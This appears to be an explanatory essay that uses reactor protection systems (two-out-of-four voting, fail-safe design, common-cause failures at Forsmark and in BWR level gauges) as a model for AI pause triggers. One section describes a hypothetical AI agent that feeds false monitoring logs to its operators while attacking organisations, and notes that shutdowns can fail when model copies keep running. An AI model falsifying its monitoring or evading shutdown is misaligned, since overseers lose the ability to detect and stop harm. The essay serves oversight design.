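# Reactor Coincidence Voting as a Model for AI Pause Triggers

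## What a reactor protection system does, and what an AI pause trigger would have to do

A reactor protection system automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements show that the plant is nearing an unsafe condition. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip, or scram. Because any one instrument can break, several instruments measure the same quantity. Each is part of a channel, the complete path from a sensor to a yes-or-no vote. The reactor trips only when at least a set number of channels vote for it, usually two out of three or two out of four. This is called coincidence voting, or M-out-of-N logic, where N is the number of channels and M is the number of votes needed for a trip.

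In 2026 American legislators proposed emergency shutdown rules for artificial intelligence. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In late November Lieu still wanted it passed before the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A requirement to have a switch does not settle when to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that nobody had made clear who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, or what would justify pulling it. Coincidence voting is one possible way to decide when to use the switch. Here, an AI pause trigger means a rule, fixed in advance, that halts or restricts an AI service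 or its computing power when specified signals occur.

### The path of one trip signal

The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, follows a single pressure signal from sensor to shutdown. In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel, and high pressure keeps that water from boiling. Too much pressure could break the system that contains the water.

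The system measures pressure through four channels, each with its own sensor. The sensor converts pressure into a varying electrical signal and sends it to a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable setpoint. Here the setpoint is 2,385 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Below the setpoint, the bistable puts out a steady voltage. At or above it, the voltage drops to zero, which counts as the channel's vote to trip the reactor.

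A channel's vote goes to two separate sets of logic, train A and train B. In each train, a relay loses its voltage and opens a contact. The channels' contacts form a network that carries battery current to a coil, which keeps a circuit breaker closed. The current still has a path when one channel's contacts are open, but when any two channels' contacts are open, the coil loses its current and the breaker opens.

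Two of these breakers, one per train, are in series on the line that powers the control rod drives. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they are in the core. The drives need power to hold the rods up, so if either breaker opens, every drive loses power and the rods fall in. The complete rule is therefore two out of four channels, then one out of two trains. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, with a switch that acts on both trains.

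All this takes time, so the setpoint has to come before the danger point. One plant's design document, on file with the NRC, describes a system that trips the reactor as a measurement approaches its safety limit. The safety analysis also assumes that channels respond more slowly than engineers measured in startup tests at several plants.

### Separation from the controls, and loss of power

The control systems that run a plant from day to day may themselves cause the emergency. A faulty controller can pull rods out when it shouldn't, and a protection system that shared parts with that controller might fail at the same moment for the same reason. The federal *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* address this risk. Criterion 24 requires the protection system to still meet all its own requirements after any single control component fails. Criterion 25 requires it to keep the fuel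 within its design limits after any single malfunction of the rod controls, including accidental withdrawal.

In practice the separation is incomplete, because the controls need some of the same readings. They get them through isolation amplifiers, which pass signals out of the protection system but let nothing back in, so a short circuit on the control side does not reach the protection side. A bad sensor can still affect both sides. If a pressure sensor wrongly reads low, the controls may raise the pressure, and the channel with that sensor will not vote to stop them. For such cases, the NRC manual describes a further requirement that the system still act after a second, independent failure. If one of four channels has the bad sensor and another is broken, the remaining two are just enough for the system to act.

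Every step of the path above needs electricity to keep the reactor running and trips without it, so a cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect on the logic as a genuine high-pressure vote. Engineers call this design fail-safe. The engineering standards of Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) define the term as the property of reaching a safe state, and staying there, on loss of activation energy. The design makes sense because the system's most likely failure, loss of input power, pushes it towards shutdown.

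This fail-safe design does not cover every case. A sensor that is stuck at a normal reading but still has power does not vote to trip. Emergency pumps are another exception because they need electricity to run, so the logic has to energise relays to start them. Criterion 23 allows for such exceptions because it requires the system to fail either into a safe state or into another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable.

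### False trips and missed trips

A protection system can make two kinds of error. A false trip, also called a spurious trip, is a shutdown when nothing dangerous is happening. A missed trip is a failure to shut down when there is real danger.

A false trip interrupts electricity production and disturbs a plant that was running well. The operator must also notify the NRC within four hours of any unplanned actuation of the protection system while the chain reaction is running. A missed trip is far worse, because the core keeps producing heat and the systems that should remove it may not start. According to the training manual, failures of the protection system accounted for only 6.3% of core-damage risk at Surry in Virginia and 1.3% at Sequoyah in Tennessee. These shares are small only because the system almost always works. If it were certain to fail, core-damage risk would be 1,300 times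 as high at Surry and 450 times as high at Sequoyah, a multiple called the "risk achievement factor".

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If engineers lower the setpoint, the reactor trips earlier in a real emergency, but it also trips on harmless fluctuations that would not have reached a higher setpoint. The number of votes required involves the same tradeoff. If one vote is enough, a single broken instrument can shut the plant down. Requiring two votes prevents this, but a real emergency must then register on two channels, and a dead channel makes missing it more likely.

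Maintenance can force a choice between a false trip and weaker protection. Some neutron detectors that operators rely on at low power have a one-out-of-two rule, so putting one into test would trip the reactor. Technicians bypass it during the test, which leaves only one detector of the pair providing protection. A two-out-of-four system can count a channel in test as a vote to trip and still need one more vote from the other three. Extra channels can ease the trade-off as well as shift it, and the arithmetic of two-out-of-three and two-out-of-four voting shows by how much.

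### Redundancy, diversity, independence and the single failure

Redundancy means that several channels do the same job, so the system still works if one fails. Diversity means that channels do the same job in different ways, so one cause is less likely to defeat them all. In the same accident, a reactor might trip on pressure or on temperature. Independence means that what happens to one channel does not affect another. The Westinghouse design achieves this largely by separating the channels physically and electrically, giving each its own cable route, opening through the containment wall, equipment rack and power source.

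The General Design Criteria set the legal minimum. Criterion 20 requires the system to act automatically. Criterion 21 contains the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure may disable the protection function. It also requires the system to keep its minimum redundancy when a channel is out of service, unless the operator can show that the system is reliable enough anyway. Criterion 22 requires that earthquakes, maintenance, testing and accidents not disable redundant channels together, and it calls for diversity "to the extent practical".

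If one event disables three channels, the regulation treats all three losses as a single failure, which the system has to survive. A designer therefore cannot meet the rule simply by buying more copies of the same instrument. Criterion 21 forbids a single fault from preventing a needed trip but does not restrict single faults that cause false trips, so a one-out-of-two system can satisfy it. Plants choose two out of four largely because they also want to keep running and to test their instruments during operation.

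IEEE 603, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives more detail. Federal regulation incorporates the 1991 edition by reference, as the NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* sets out, so the standard has the force of law. Which edition applies depends partly on when a plant got its licence. The NRC's draft guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), accompanies a rulemaking that adds the 2018 edition. Much of the draft concerns digital equipment. Data links can carry a fault between channels even when their power supplies and cables are separate, so the NRC staff ask for independent communication too.

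Common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several channels fail, is hard to guard against. The General Design Criteria list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters still needing work. Manufacturers have a partial remedy. Westinghouse's *Plant Protection System* describes a second, smaller system, running on different hardware and software, that can trip the reactor if a common fault disables the first.

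### The parts of an AI pause trigger

An AI pause trigger would need the same working parts as a reactor trip, plus a rule for starting again.

| Part | In a reactor | In an AI pause trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Pressure, temperature, neutron level | An alert from the developer's monitoring, odd network traffic at a cloud provider, a report from a company whose systems an AI agent has entered |
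| Threshold | The setpoint | A written condition that turns each kind of evidence into yes or no |
| Vote | Two of four channels | A set number of separate sources, within a stated time |
| Means of halting | Breakers open and rods fall | Revoking credentials, withdrawing a model, disconnecting hardware |
| Restart | A deliberate act by operators | A named person or body, and the evidence it must see first |

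The parts of the two systems would correspond less closely in use than they do in description. Four pressure sensors in a reactor measure the same quantity at the same time, but evidence about an AI system would be of several kinds and might arrive hours apart. The voting rule would therefore need a coincidence window, the time within which votes must overlap to count as agreement. Thresholds are also harder to set, because pressure is a number, whereas someone has to judge whether an agent's behaviour is an emergency or a bug.

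Unlike water pressure, an AI system might adapt to the instruments that measure it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), considers a system that might feed false monitoring data to the people running it. In the paper's illustration, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while its owner's logs show no sign of the attacks. A channel that relies on logs the AI can rewrite breaks the principle behind Criterion 24, because the AI would be supplying the evidence for its own protection system. Reports from outside victims would be slower but harder for the agent to falsify.

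Reactors and AI systems differ most in how they are halted. Dropping the control rods is the right response to nearly every reactor emergency that calls for a trip. For AI there is a range of actions, and *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) points out that each has its own owner, who may not be the developer. A pause might cover one model, one service built on it, or a whole data centre. The broader the halt, the more unrelated work it stops. Colgan and colleagues list the options in escalating order, from monitoring to cutting the electricity. In between are revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility and compelling disconnection from networks. Any of these can fail. For example, withdrawing a model does not stop copies already running on machines the developer does not control.

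The voting rule also depends on how much the trigger would shut down. One vote might be enough to suspend a single agent for ten minutes, because a mistake would do little harm, but few people would accept one vote as enough to shut down a data centre that also serves hospitals.

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when it loses power, but cutting a data centre's grid power, the last option, may not stop it. Colgan and colleagues report that when two recent events cut data centres off from the grid, on-site backup power kept them running, as their designers intended. To make an AI trigger fail-safe in the reactor sense, engineers would have to build in something like a permission signal that must keep arriving for the system to go on working. Every network fault would then count as a vote to pause.

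People could play at least three roles in an AI pause trigger. As a backup, they could order a halt when the automatic system does not, as reactor operators can. With human confirmation, they would have to approve a halt before it happens. With a provisional pause, the system would halt first and people would then decide whether to continue the pause. The choice matters because an attacker could try to force an unnecessary pause or block a necessary one, and people can be deceived too. The remaining questions are how much requiring independent signals to agree would reduce false alarms, whether it would make the trigger easier or harder to deceive, and how human confirmation would change each of those results.

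## Two-out-of-three and two-out-of-four logic in a pressurised water reactor

A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure in a pressurised water reactor. Electric heaters boil some of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to lower it. In the Westinghouse plant that the NRC manual describes, four transmitters measure the pressure in this tank. The normal reading is 2,235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure).

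If the pressure rises, the ordinary controls respond well before the protection system does. The spray valves start to open at 2,260 psig and are fully open at 2,310. Two relief valves let steam out at about 2,335 psig. The reactor trips only at 2,385 psig, when at least two of the four transmitters read that high, and operators cannot block this trip. If the pressure falls, the reactor trips at 1,865 psig, again on two out of four transmitters. At 1,807 psig the plant starts emergency water injection, because the cooling circuit may have a leak. Older Westinghouse units start the injection on two out of three transmitters, and later units on two out of four.

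The relief valves have a stricter rule, because one that opens by mistake is in effect a small leak in the cooling circuit. Each valve opens automatically only when two separate signals agree, with no third signal to make up for one that fails. A valve that fails to open matters less, because spring-loaded safety valves, which need no signal, open if the pressure keeps rising. The designers applied different voting rules to the same set of transmitters, depending on which mistake would do more harm.

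### When one channel fails or goes into test

An exam question for reactor operators, *Q10 — RPS PZR Pressure Channel Failure*, gives three of a reactor's pressure channels a normal reading of 2,235 psig and a fourth a reading of zero. It asks how many of the working channels must vote to trip the reactor on low pressure. The answer is one, because zero is below the low-pressure setpoint and the failed channel is therefore already voting to trip. The failed channel can't vote for the high-pressure trip, which needs votes from two of the other three. The fault therefore raises the chance of both a false low-pressure trip and a missed high-pressure trip.

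A technician can also deliberately bypass a channel, which removes its vote, or place it in trip, which makes it a permanent vote for shutdown.

| State of one channel | Votes still needed for the high-pressure trip | Votes still needed for the low-pressure trip |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Two of four | Two of four |
| Transmitter stuck at zero | Two of the other three | One of the other three |
| Bypassed | Two of the other three | Two of the other three |
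| Placed in trip | One of the other three | One of the other three |

The NRC manual describes a test performed with the channel in trip. The bistable is the electronic switch that casts the channel's vote. The technician first turns a switch that disconnects the bistable from the logic, which has the same effect on the logic as a real vote. The technician then feeds in an artificial pressure signal and raises it until a lamp goes out, which confirms that the bistable acts at the right setpoint. If the technician forgets to turn the switch first, an alarm sounds in the control room. Both trains of logic stay in service throughout the test.

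Some channels can still vote while they are being tested. Technicians test the neutron detectors used at high power by adding a test signal to the live signal, which leaves the channel connected. Testing a trip breaker is riskier, because a bypass breaker must carry the current around it, and the train that controls the trip breaker counts as out of service during the test. An interlock therefore opens both of the plant's bypass breakers if anyone tries to close them at the same time.

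### How often each voting rule goes wrong

Engineers abbreviate two-out-of-three to 2oo3. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists 1oo1, 1oo2, 2oo2 and 2oo3 as the most common arrangements in the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants.

To compare these rules, let p be the probability that a channel votes to trip when there is no danger, and q the probability that it fails to vote when there is. Assume for now that one channel's mistakes do not make another's more likely.

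In a 2oo3 system, a false trip needs at least two false votes. If each channel has probability p of voting falsely, exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability p × p × (1 − p), and all three can be wrong in one way, with probability p × p × p. If p is 1%, the total is 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or 0.0298%.

The same reasoning works for any M and N. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k channels out of N. Then:

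Probability of a false trip = the sum, for k from M to N, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

A missed trip happens when fewer than M channels vote, which means that at least N − M + 1 of them have failed to. So:

Probability of a missed trip = the sum, for k from N − M + 1 to N, of C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

With each channel wrong 1% of the time in either direction, the formulas give these results:

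| Rule | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1oo2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2oo2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2oo3 | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |
| 2oo4 | 0.0592% | 0.0004% |
| 3oo4 | 0.0004% | 0.0592% |

With two channels, a designer can reduce false trips only by accepting more missed trips, or the reverse. Two-out-of-three logic makes both errors more than 30 times rarer than they are with a single channel. Adding a fourth channel while still requiring two votes roughly doubles the false trips, because six pairs of channels could be wrong together instead of three. It also makes missed trips 75 times rarer, because three channels must fail to vote instead of two.

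The fourth channel reduces missed trips and, more importantly, makes testing easier, but it does not reduce false trips. If technicians bypass one channel of a 2oo3 system, the remaining pair works as 2oo2 and misses 1.99% of real emergencies. If they place it in trip, the pair works as 1oo2 and trips falsely 1.99% of the time. A 2oo4 system with one channel bypassed becomes 2oo3, which still has low rates of both errors. With one channel in trip it becomes 1oo3, which misses only 0.0001% of real emergencies but trips falsely 2.97% of the time. Operators who test often would therefore prefer to bypass the channel being tested.

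Four channels are not universal, however. Westinghouse plants with three cooling loops generally have three, while those with two or four loops have four.

The preference for 2oo4 over 3oo4 also depends on how the channels tend to fail. Suppose each channel votes falsely 5% of the time but misses 1% of real emergencies. Moving from 2oo4 to 3oo4 then cuts false trips from 1.4% to 0.048% but raises missed trips from 0.0004% to 0.059%. Someone designing an AI pause trigger with unreliable alarms might accept that trade-off, but it would make little sense for a reactor with good pressure transmitters.

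### Why engineers moved to coincidence, and the boiling water version

Engineers were designing coincidence voting into commercial reactors by 1960. *A dual-channel reactor protection system for nuclear power plants* (Bartu, 1960) describes a General Electric system similar to the one at Dresden, an early nuclear power station in Illinois. The system used ordinary commercial components, and coincidence circuits made it reliable enough for a power plant.

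Testing was another reason to use coincidence. The High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had three independent channels. *Features of, and Operating Experience with, the HFIR Protection System* (Bates, Epler and Oakes, 1968) reports that the reactor's designers chose coincidence so that staff could test and repair a complete channel while the reactor ran.

Some trips still need only a single channel. In the Westinghouse plant, above about 39% power, the reactor trips if the breaker on any one coolant pump opens. The NRC manual lists this trip as a supplement to the flow sensors, which use two-out-of-three voting in each loop.

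Boiling water reactors, which boil water in the reactor vessel and send the steam to the turbine, use a different arrangement called "one-out-of-two taken twice". Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* explains it for a design with four channels, A to D. Channels A and C belong to one trip system, and B and D to the other. A vote from either of its channels trips a system, but both systems must trip before the control rods go in. Each rod has two small air valves, one controlled by each trip system, and the rod moves only when both valves have lost power.

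High pressure on channels A and B shuts the reactor down, but high pressure on A and C produces only a half trip, even though two of the four channels have voted. Only four of the six possible pairs of votes shut the reactor down.

With the same 1% error rates, a false trip requires at least one false vote in each pair, which has a probability of 0.0199 × 0.0199, or 0.0396%. A missed trip requires both channels of the same pair to fail, which has a probability of about 2 × 0.0001, or 0.02%. Compared with 2oo4, this arrangement has a third fewer false trips but misses about 50 times as many real emergencies. It still tolerates any single failure, as the single-failure criterion requires.

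In return, the plant gets two halves with separate power supplies, and staff can test one at a time. *PBAPS UFSAR* (2023), the safety analysis report for the Peach Bottom boiling water plant in Pennsylvania, describes how operators trip one half with a button, reset it, and then do the same with the other. Loss of power to one half also causes a half trip. During a half trip, a vote from either channel in the other half completes the shutdown, so the plant is running on a one-out-of-two rule.

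The manual trip at Peach Bottom follows the same pattern. An operator has to press two buttons, one for each half, whereas either of the two manual switches in the Westinghouse plant is enough.

### How long the votes have to overlap

The calculation so far treats all votes as simultaneous. In a working plant, each vote starts and ends, so the result also depends on the length of the coincidence window.

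In the Westinghouse system, a channel's vote normally lasts only while its reading is beyond the setpoint. If two channels each record a brief spike a minute apart, the reactor does not trip. At Peach Bottom, a tripped half stays tripped until an operator resets it by hand, which works only after the original condition has cleared. A vote from the other half can therefore complete the shutdown minutes later, even if the first reading has returned to normal. Once a full trip begins, the system blocks any reset for ten seconds so that the shutdown can finish.

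Duration matters because the number of false trips per year depends on it. Suppose each channel produces false votes at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, and each false vote lasts for a time τ (tau), measured in years. The chance that a given channel is falsely voting at any moment is then about λτ. For a false trip, one channel must start a false vote while M − 1 others already have one in progress. Any of the N channels could be the last to start, and there are C(N − 1, M − 1) ways to choose the others. So:

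False trips per year ≈ N × C(N − 1, M − 1) × λ^M × τ^(M − 1)

This gives 6λ²τ for 2oo3 and 12λ²τ for 2oo4. For 3oo4 it gives 12λ³τ². The formula assumes independent channels and false votes that are short compared with the time between them. If each channel produces one false vote a year, the average time between false trips is:

| Rule | Each false vote lasts 8 hours | Each false vote lasts a week |
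|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2oo3 | 183 years | 8.7 years |
| 2oo4 | 91 years | 4.3 years |
| 3oo4 | About 100,000 years | 227 years |

A channel that fails toward a trip keeps voting to trip until someone repairs it or takes it out of service. Repairing it within a shift rather than a week makes false trips 21 times rarer under either two-vote rule, a bigger improvement than most changes to the rule itself would bring.

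Testing can undo much of this. Suppose technicians test each of four channels every three months, placing the channel in trip for the four hours each test takes. For 64 hours a year, one false vote from any of the other three channels will shut the reactor down. If each channel casts one false vote a year, testing alone will cause a false trip every 46 years, about twice the rate from all the chance overlaps of eight-hour faults in the table. Most false reactor trips by American protection systems have happened during maintenance or testing.

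A short window could miss a real emergency, because the emergency may reach different instruments at different times. In a reactor, pressure changes reach all four transmitters almost together, so the votes overlap easily. The window for an AI pause trigger might have to be hours or days long. Doubling the window would double the rate of false pauses under a two-vote rule and quadruple it under a three-vote rule, although the three-vote rate would start much lower.

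### Several measurements for the same accident

Four pressure transmitters give no protection against an accident that barely changes the pressure. The Westinghouse system therefore monitors many quantities, each with its own vote, and any one of these votes can trip the reactor.

If control rods start to withdraw by mistake while the reactor is at power, the number of neutrons rises, and two of four detectors trip the reactor at 109% of full power. The water also heats up more as it passes through the core, and two further trips compare that temperature rise with limits that the system calculates continuously. The expanding water raises the level in the pressuriser, where two of three gauges trip the reactor at 92%, and the pressure may also reach its trip point of 2,385 psig. According to *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999),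 most upsets in a Westinghouse plant would generate at least three different trip signals.

Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor starts its emergency equipment in a similar way. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists four measurements that can trigger the start: pressuriser pressure, steam line pressure, coolant temperature and containment pressure. Each has its own two-out-of-four vote, and either of two manual controls can also start the equipment.

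Any one quantity can trip the reactor, so the chances of a false trip add up. Three quantities, each with the 2oo4 rule and 1% errors, produce a false trip 0.18% of the time. A missed trip requires all three to fail, so those chances multiply, to about 6 in 100 million billion. No real system is that reliable, which indicates that the calculation is wrong to assume independent failures. Even the measurements overlap, because each pressure transmitter also supplies a reading to one of the calculated temperature limits, and a low pressure reading lowers that limit. The transmitter stuck at zero in the operators' exam would vote for the low-pressure trip and also bring its channel closer to a temperature trip.

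Voting separately on each quantity is called local coincidence. The alternative is general coincidence, in which each channel monitors several quantities and votes if any of them looks wrong. The system then counts the votes, even if the channels voted for different reasons. Oak Ridge's reactor used this method, with seven inputs to each of its three channels. Peach Bottom also uses it, so a high-pressure signal in one half of its protection system and a low-water-level signal in the other will shut the reactor down.

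General coincidence can catch an emergency that shows up as high pressure on one channel and low water on another. Local coincidence would miss it because each quantity would have only one vote. But general coincidence also makes it more likely that unrelated faults will combine to cause a false trip. If each of seven inputs is falsely alarming 1% of the time, a channel that votes to trip on any of them does so falsely 6.8% of the time. A 2oo3 vote among such channels produces a false trip 1.3% of the time. Seven separate 2oo3 votes, one for each quantity, produce one 0.21% of the time, about a sixth as often. Bates and colleagues acknowledged that some designers preferred local coincidence for this reason, but called their own operating experience "entirely satisfactory". By October 1967 their reactor had run at full power for 13 months.

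An AI pause trigger would probably have to use general coincidence, because there might be only one source for each kind of evidence.

### What the operating records show

In the late 1960s, designers expected a reactor to fail to trip during an upset less than once in a million years, because the protection system had so much redundancy. So they did not design plants to survive a failure to trip. In 1969 an advisory committee to the American regulator warned that shared failures might make a failure to trip more likely. A 1973 study estimated the chance of failure at about 7 in 100,000 each time the system had to act.

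Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, later estimated how often the protection system would fail on demand, using records from American Westinghouse plants between 1984 and 1995. The system as a whole had not failed in that period, so they worked from failures of its parts. They reviewed about 15,000 reports, roughly 1,000 of which described relevant component failures, and combined the results in a model of the whole system. For plants with the older analogue channels, the average estimate was 2.2 failures per 100,000 demands (uncertainty range 0.6 to 5.7), or about one in 45,000. When the model also counted an operator pressing the manual trip switch, the estimate fell to about one in 180,000.

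These estimates are for equipment from a generation ago and don't cover false trips, but they are still useful for checking the formulas above. In the 1999 paper, Eide and colleagues estimated the chance that one pressure transmitter would fail to detect high pressure at 1.2 in 10,000. If the four transmitters failed independently, at least three would fail together about 7 times in a trillion demands. The paper's estimate was 2.1 in a million, some 300,000 times higher, because it included failures with a shared cause.

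Both estimates rest on few observed failures. The single-transmitter estimate is based on three doubtful reports in 5,832 demands, which the analysts weighted as the equivalent of 0.2 failures. The estimate for three or more failing together also relies on a statistical model, because the records contained no case in which all the components in a large group failed from one cause. However, these uncertainties are too small to explain the gap between the two estimates. In the study as a whole, shared causes accounted for about 95% of the chance of a missed trip.

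In the plants with analogue channels, channel failures contributed 24% of the risk and the two trains of logic behind them contributed 63%, so the four-way vote was not the weakest part of the system either. Most of the trains' share came from a pair of circuit cards, one in each train, that passed the trip signal to the breaker. Maintenance work had disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, though staff found the fault before restarting the reactor. The manual trip switch helps so much in the model because its signal bypasses these cards.

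The nearest public measure of false trips is the number of unplanned shutdowns, which also includes shutdowns the plant needed. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had several a year, and the rate is now well below one. Voting cannot explain much of that fall, because these plants already used two-out-of-three and two-out-of-four logic when it began. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as better maintenance and fewer faults in the equipment that feeds water to the plant or controls its turbine.

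The Oconee plant in South Carolina, for example, suffered trips in the 1990s because single weak points in its analogue controls could upset the whole plant, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A report commissioned by its owner, Duke Energy, recommended adding redundant digital equipment to several control systems, including those for the rods and the turbine. The protection system could have been working perfectly when faults in these non-safety systems shut the reactor down.

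By the time of the 1998 study, about 15% of Westinghouse plants had replaced the analogue signal processing in their protection systems with a digital system, Eagle-21, which tests itself continuously while the reactor runs. The chance of a missed trip was almost the same, at 2.0 per 100,000 demands with Eagle-21 and 2.2 with the analogue system. Eagle-21 made the channels more reliable, but its signals still went to the same two trains and the same pair of cards.

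## When redundant channels fail together: boiling water reactor level gauges and Forsmark

The voting formulas multiply the channels' error rates, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. In 1992 American regulators learned that one physical effect could make several water-level gauges in a boiling water reactor give false readings at the same time. In 2006 a single voltage surge disabled two of the four emergency power trains at the Swedish reactor Forsmark 1.

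### Gas in the level gauges

A boiling water reactor has to keep its core under water, so a low water level trips the reactor and starts emergency cooling. NRC staff describe a level gauge with a reference leg, a variable leg, and a transmitter that measures the pressure difference between them. The reference leg is a column of water that should stay the same height, because steam condensing in a chamber at the top keeps it full. The variable leg connects to the water in the reactor vessel. When the level in the vessel falls, the pressure difference grows and the gauge gives a lower reading.

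Gases that do not condense with the steam can dissolve in the reference leg during normal operation. High pressure keeps them dissolved, but if the pressure drops quickly, they bubble out, as in an opened bottle of soda water, and push some of the water out of the leg. The pressure difference then shrinks and the gauge reads too high, so the channel may not vote for the low-level trip when it should. Adding gauges of the same type would help little, because each has a reference leg and the same pressure drop affects them all.

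The problem came to light at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-54* (1992), the owner warned in July 1992 that some gauges at the Millstone 1 reactor could be wrong after a sudden loss of pressure. It estimated that, at worst, the error could reach 15 or 20 feet. An association of reactor owners replied that the error would not exceed 4 inches if plants had followed the manufacturer's installation advice. NRC staff later credited the engineer Paul Blanch with bringing the matter to their attention.

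Millstone 1 had two makes of gauge. The owner believed that the Yarway gauges, which started the safety systems automatically, were immune to the fault. The operators read the GE/MAC gauges, which were vulnerable to it. After a sudden loss of pressure, the automatic systems would therefore have acted correctly, but operators misled by their gauges might then have taken the wrong action by hand.

In August the NRC wrote to every operator of a boiling water reactor. In the letter, *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992), the staff accepted that the plants could keep running for the time being. Large errors would appear only after the pressure had fallen abruptly below 450 psig, and by then the gauges would already have started emergency cooling. Other signals would start it too. The staff also thought it unlikely that all the gauges would be wrong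 by the same amount, because each plant had two or four reference legs and the amount of gas in each depended on its leaks and shape. Operators would see the gauges disagree and know something was wrong.

That last argument is good for people comparing displays but weaker for automatic voting. If one gauge reads two feet too high and another reads three feet too high, an operator can see the mismatch, but both channels may still fail to vote.

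In January 1993, operators at the WNP-2 plant in Washington State saw a gauge error of 32 inches that took about two hours to disappear during a routine cooldown. The pressure had been falling slowly, and the NRC staff had expected slow drops to produce smaller errors. The staff concluded in the NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993) that the problem was "real and not theoretical".

The event also exposed a kind of accident that the staff's earlier reasoning did not cover. While a reactor is cooling down, a wrongly set valve can drain water from the vessel, as had happened at several plants. A low-water signal is supposed to close off the leak automatically, but it will not if several gauges read too high. The owners' association calculated that in the worst case the core could reach 1,100°C in 16 minutes if nothing replaced the water. Because such an accident begins at low pressure, the plant could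 not count on the gauges acting before the gas came out.

The NRC gave operators 15 days to monitor the gauges more closely, restrict work on valves that could drain the vessel, and warn their staff about misleading readings. It also asked for equipment changes at the next cold shutdown after 30 July. Most plants chose to feed a continuous trickle of water through the reference legs, which keeps dissolved gas from moving down them.

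### One voltage surge at Forsmark

Forsmark 1 is a boiling water reactor on Sweden's east coast. It had four electrical trains, A to D, each with its own batteries and diesel generator, and any two could power the plant in an emergency. At 13:20 on 25 July 2006, workers in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit by opening a switch that was carrying current. According to the NRC (2007), the voltage at the plant's generators fell to about half its normal value for 0.3 seconds. Breakers then cut the plant off from the main grid, which removed most of the generators' load, and their voltage jumped to about 120% of normal for a second.

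The surge reached all four trains. Each had an uninterruptible power supply, in which a rectifier charges the batteries and an inverter turns battery current into alternating current for instruments and controls. The units in trains A and B switched themselves off. Those in C and D kept working because slight differences in the circuits leading to them, which nobody had designed as protection, made the surge a little weaker.

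All four backup diesel generators started, but those in A and B could not supply their trains. Their speed sensors drew power from the supplies that had failed, so the controls registered the start as too slow and stopped the engines.

The trip itself worked. According to a timeline from KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear industry's training centre, train A's instruments lost power 18 seconds after the short circuit, and channel A of the protection system tripped. Channel B did the same at 35 seconds, and with two of four channels tripped, the control rods went in. Both channels tripped because they lost power, not because they measured anything dangerous, so a single fault outside the plant had produced the agreement that coincidence voting requires. This outcome was safe, as the fail-safe design intended, but the same mechanism could shut down a healthy reactor.

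The two remaining trains kept the core cool. The water level fell but stayed at least 1.9 metres above the top of the core. The operators had lost many of their control room displays, including the lights that confirmed that half of the control rods were in. They worked out from the neutron detectors that the chain reaction had stopped. After 22 minutes they reconnected trains A and B to outside power by hand. Swedish plants follow a rule that automatic systems must be able to handle the first 30 minutes of any incident, so the operators could act sooner but did not have to.

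According to KSU, trains A and B would have regained power automatically if not for a second fault. In 2005 technicians had installed new relays to disconnect the generators when their frequency fell too low, but had wired them in the wrong order. Tests after the installation did not reveal the mistake.

How close the plant came to an accident depends on which further failures one assumes. According to KSU, which the plants' owners jointly own, the operator and the regulator judged that even if all four trains had failed, staff would have had enough time to restore power from the normal supply. If all the diesels and the regional grid had also been unavailable, staff would have had 40 to 60 minutes, and some fuel damage could have followed. A meltdown would have been very probable only after eight hours without power in any train.

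The Swedish regulators SKI and SSI still took the event seriously, and in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) they classed it as a common-cause failure that had not been foreseen in the plant's safety analysis. The power supplies had replaced older mechanical equipment that tolerated disturbances better. Tests showed that the rectifiers could not reliably block a steep voltage change of more than 25%. The protection settings for the inverters and rectifiers were also so close that an inverter could switch off first, which cut off the batteries as well.

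SKI set five conditions for a restart, as the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006) reported. The operator had to make the battery-backed network withstand larger surges, secure the supply from the diesels, and keep the control room displays working when power failed. It also had to make a nearby gas turbine controllable from the control room and finalize the instructions there, but it did not have to add a fifth train. Engineers changed the protection settings, and the European Nuclear Society lists an assured direct-current supply for the diesels among the improvements. The reactor restarted at the end of September, and the shutdown cost Forsmark an estimated 1.5 billion kronor in lost revenue, according to Vattenfall's *Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate permits restart of Forsmark 1 and 2*. Oskarshamn 1, which had a similar design, stayed shut until January 2007 while its owner rebuilt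 the system.

### The beta-factor model

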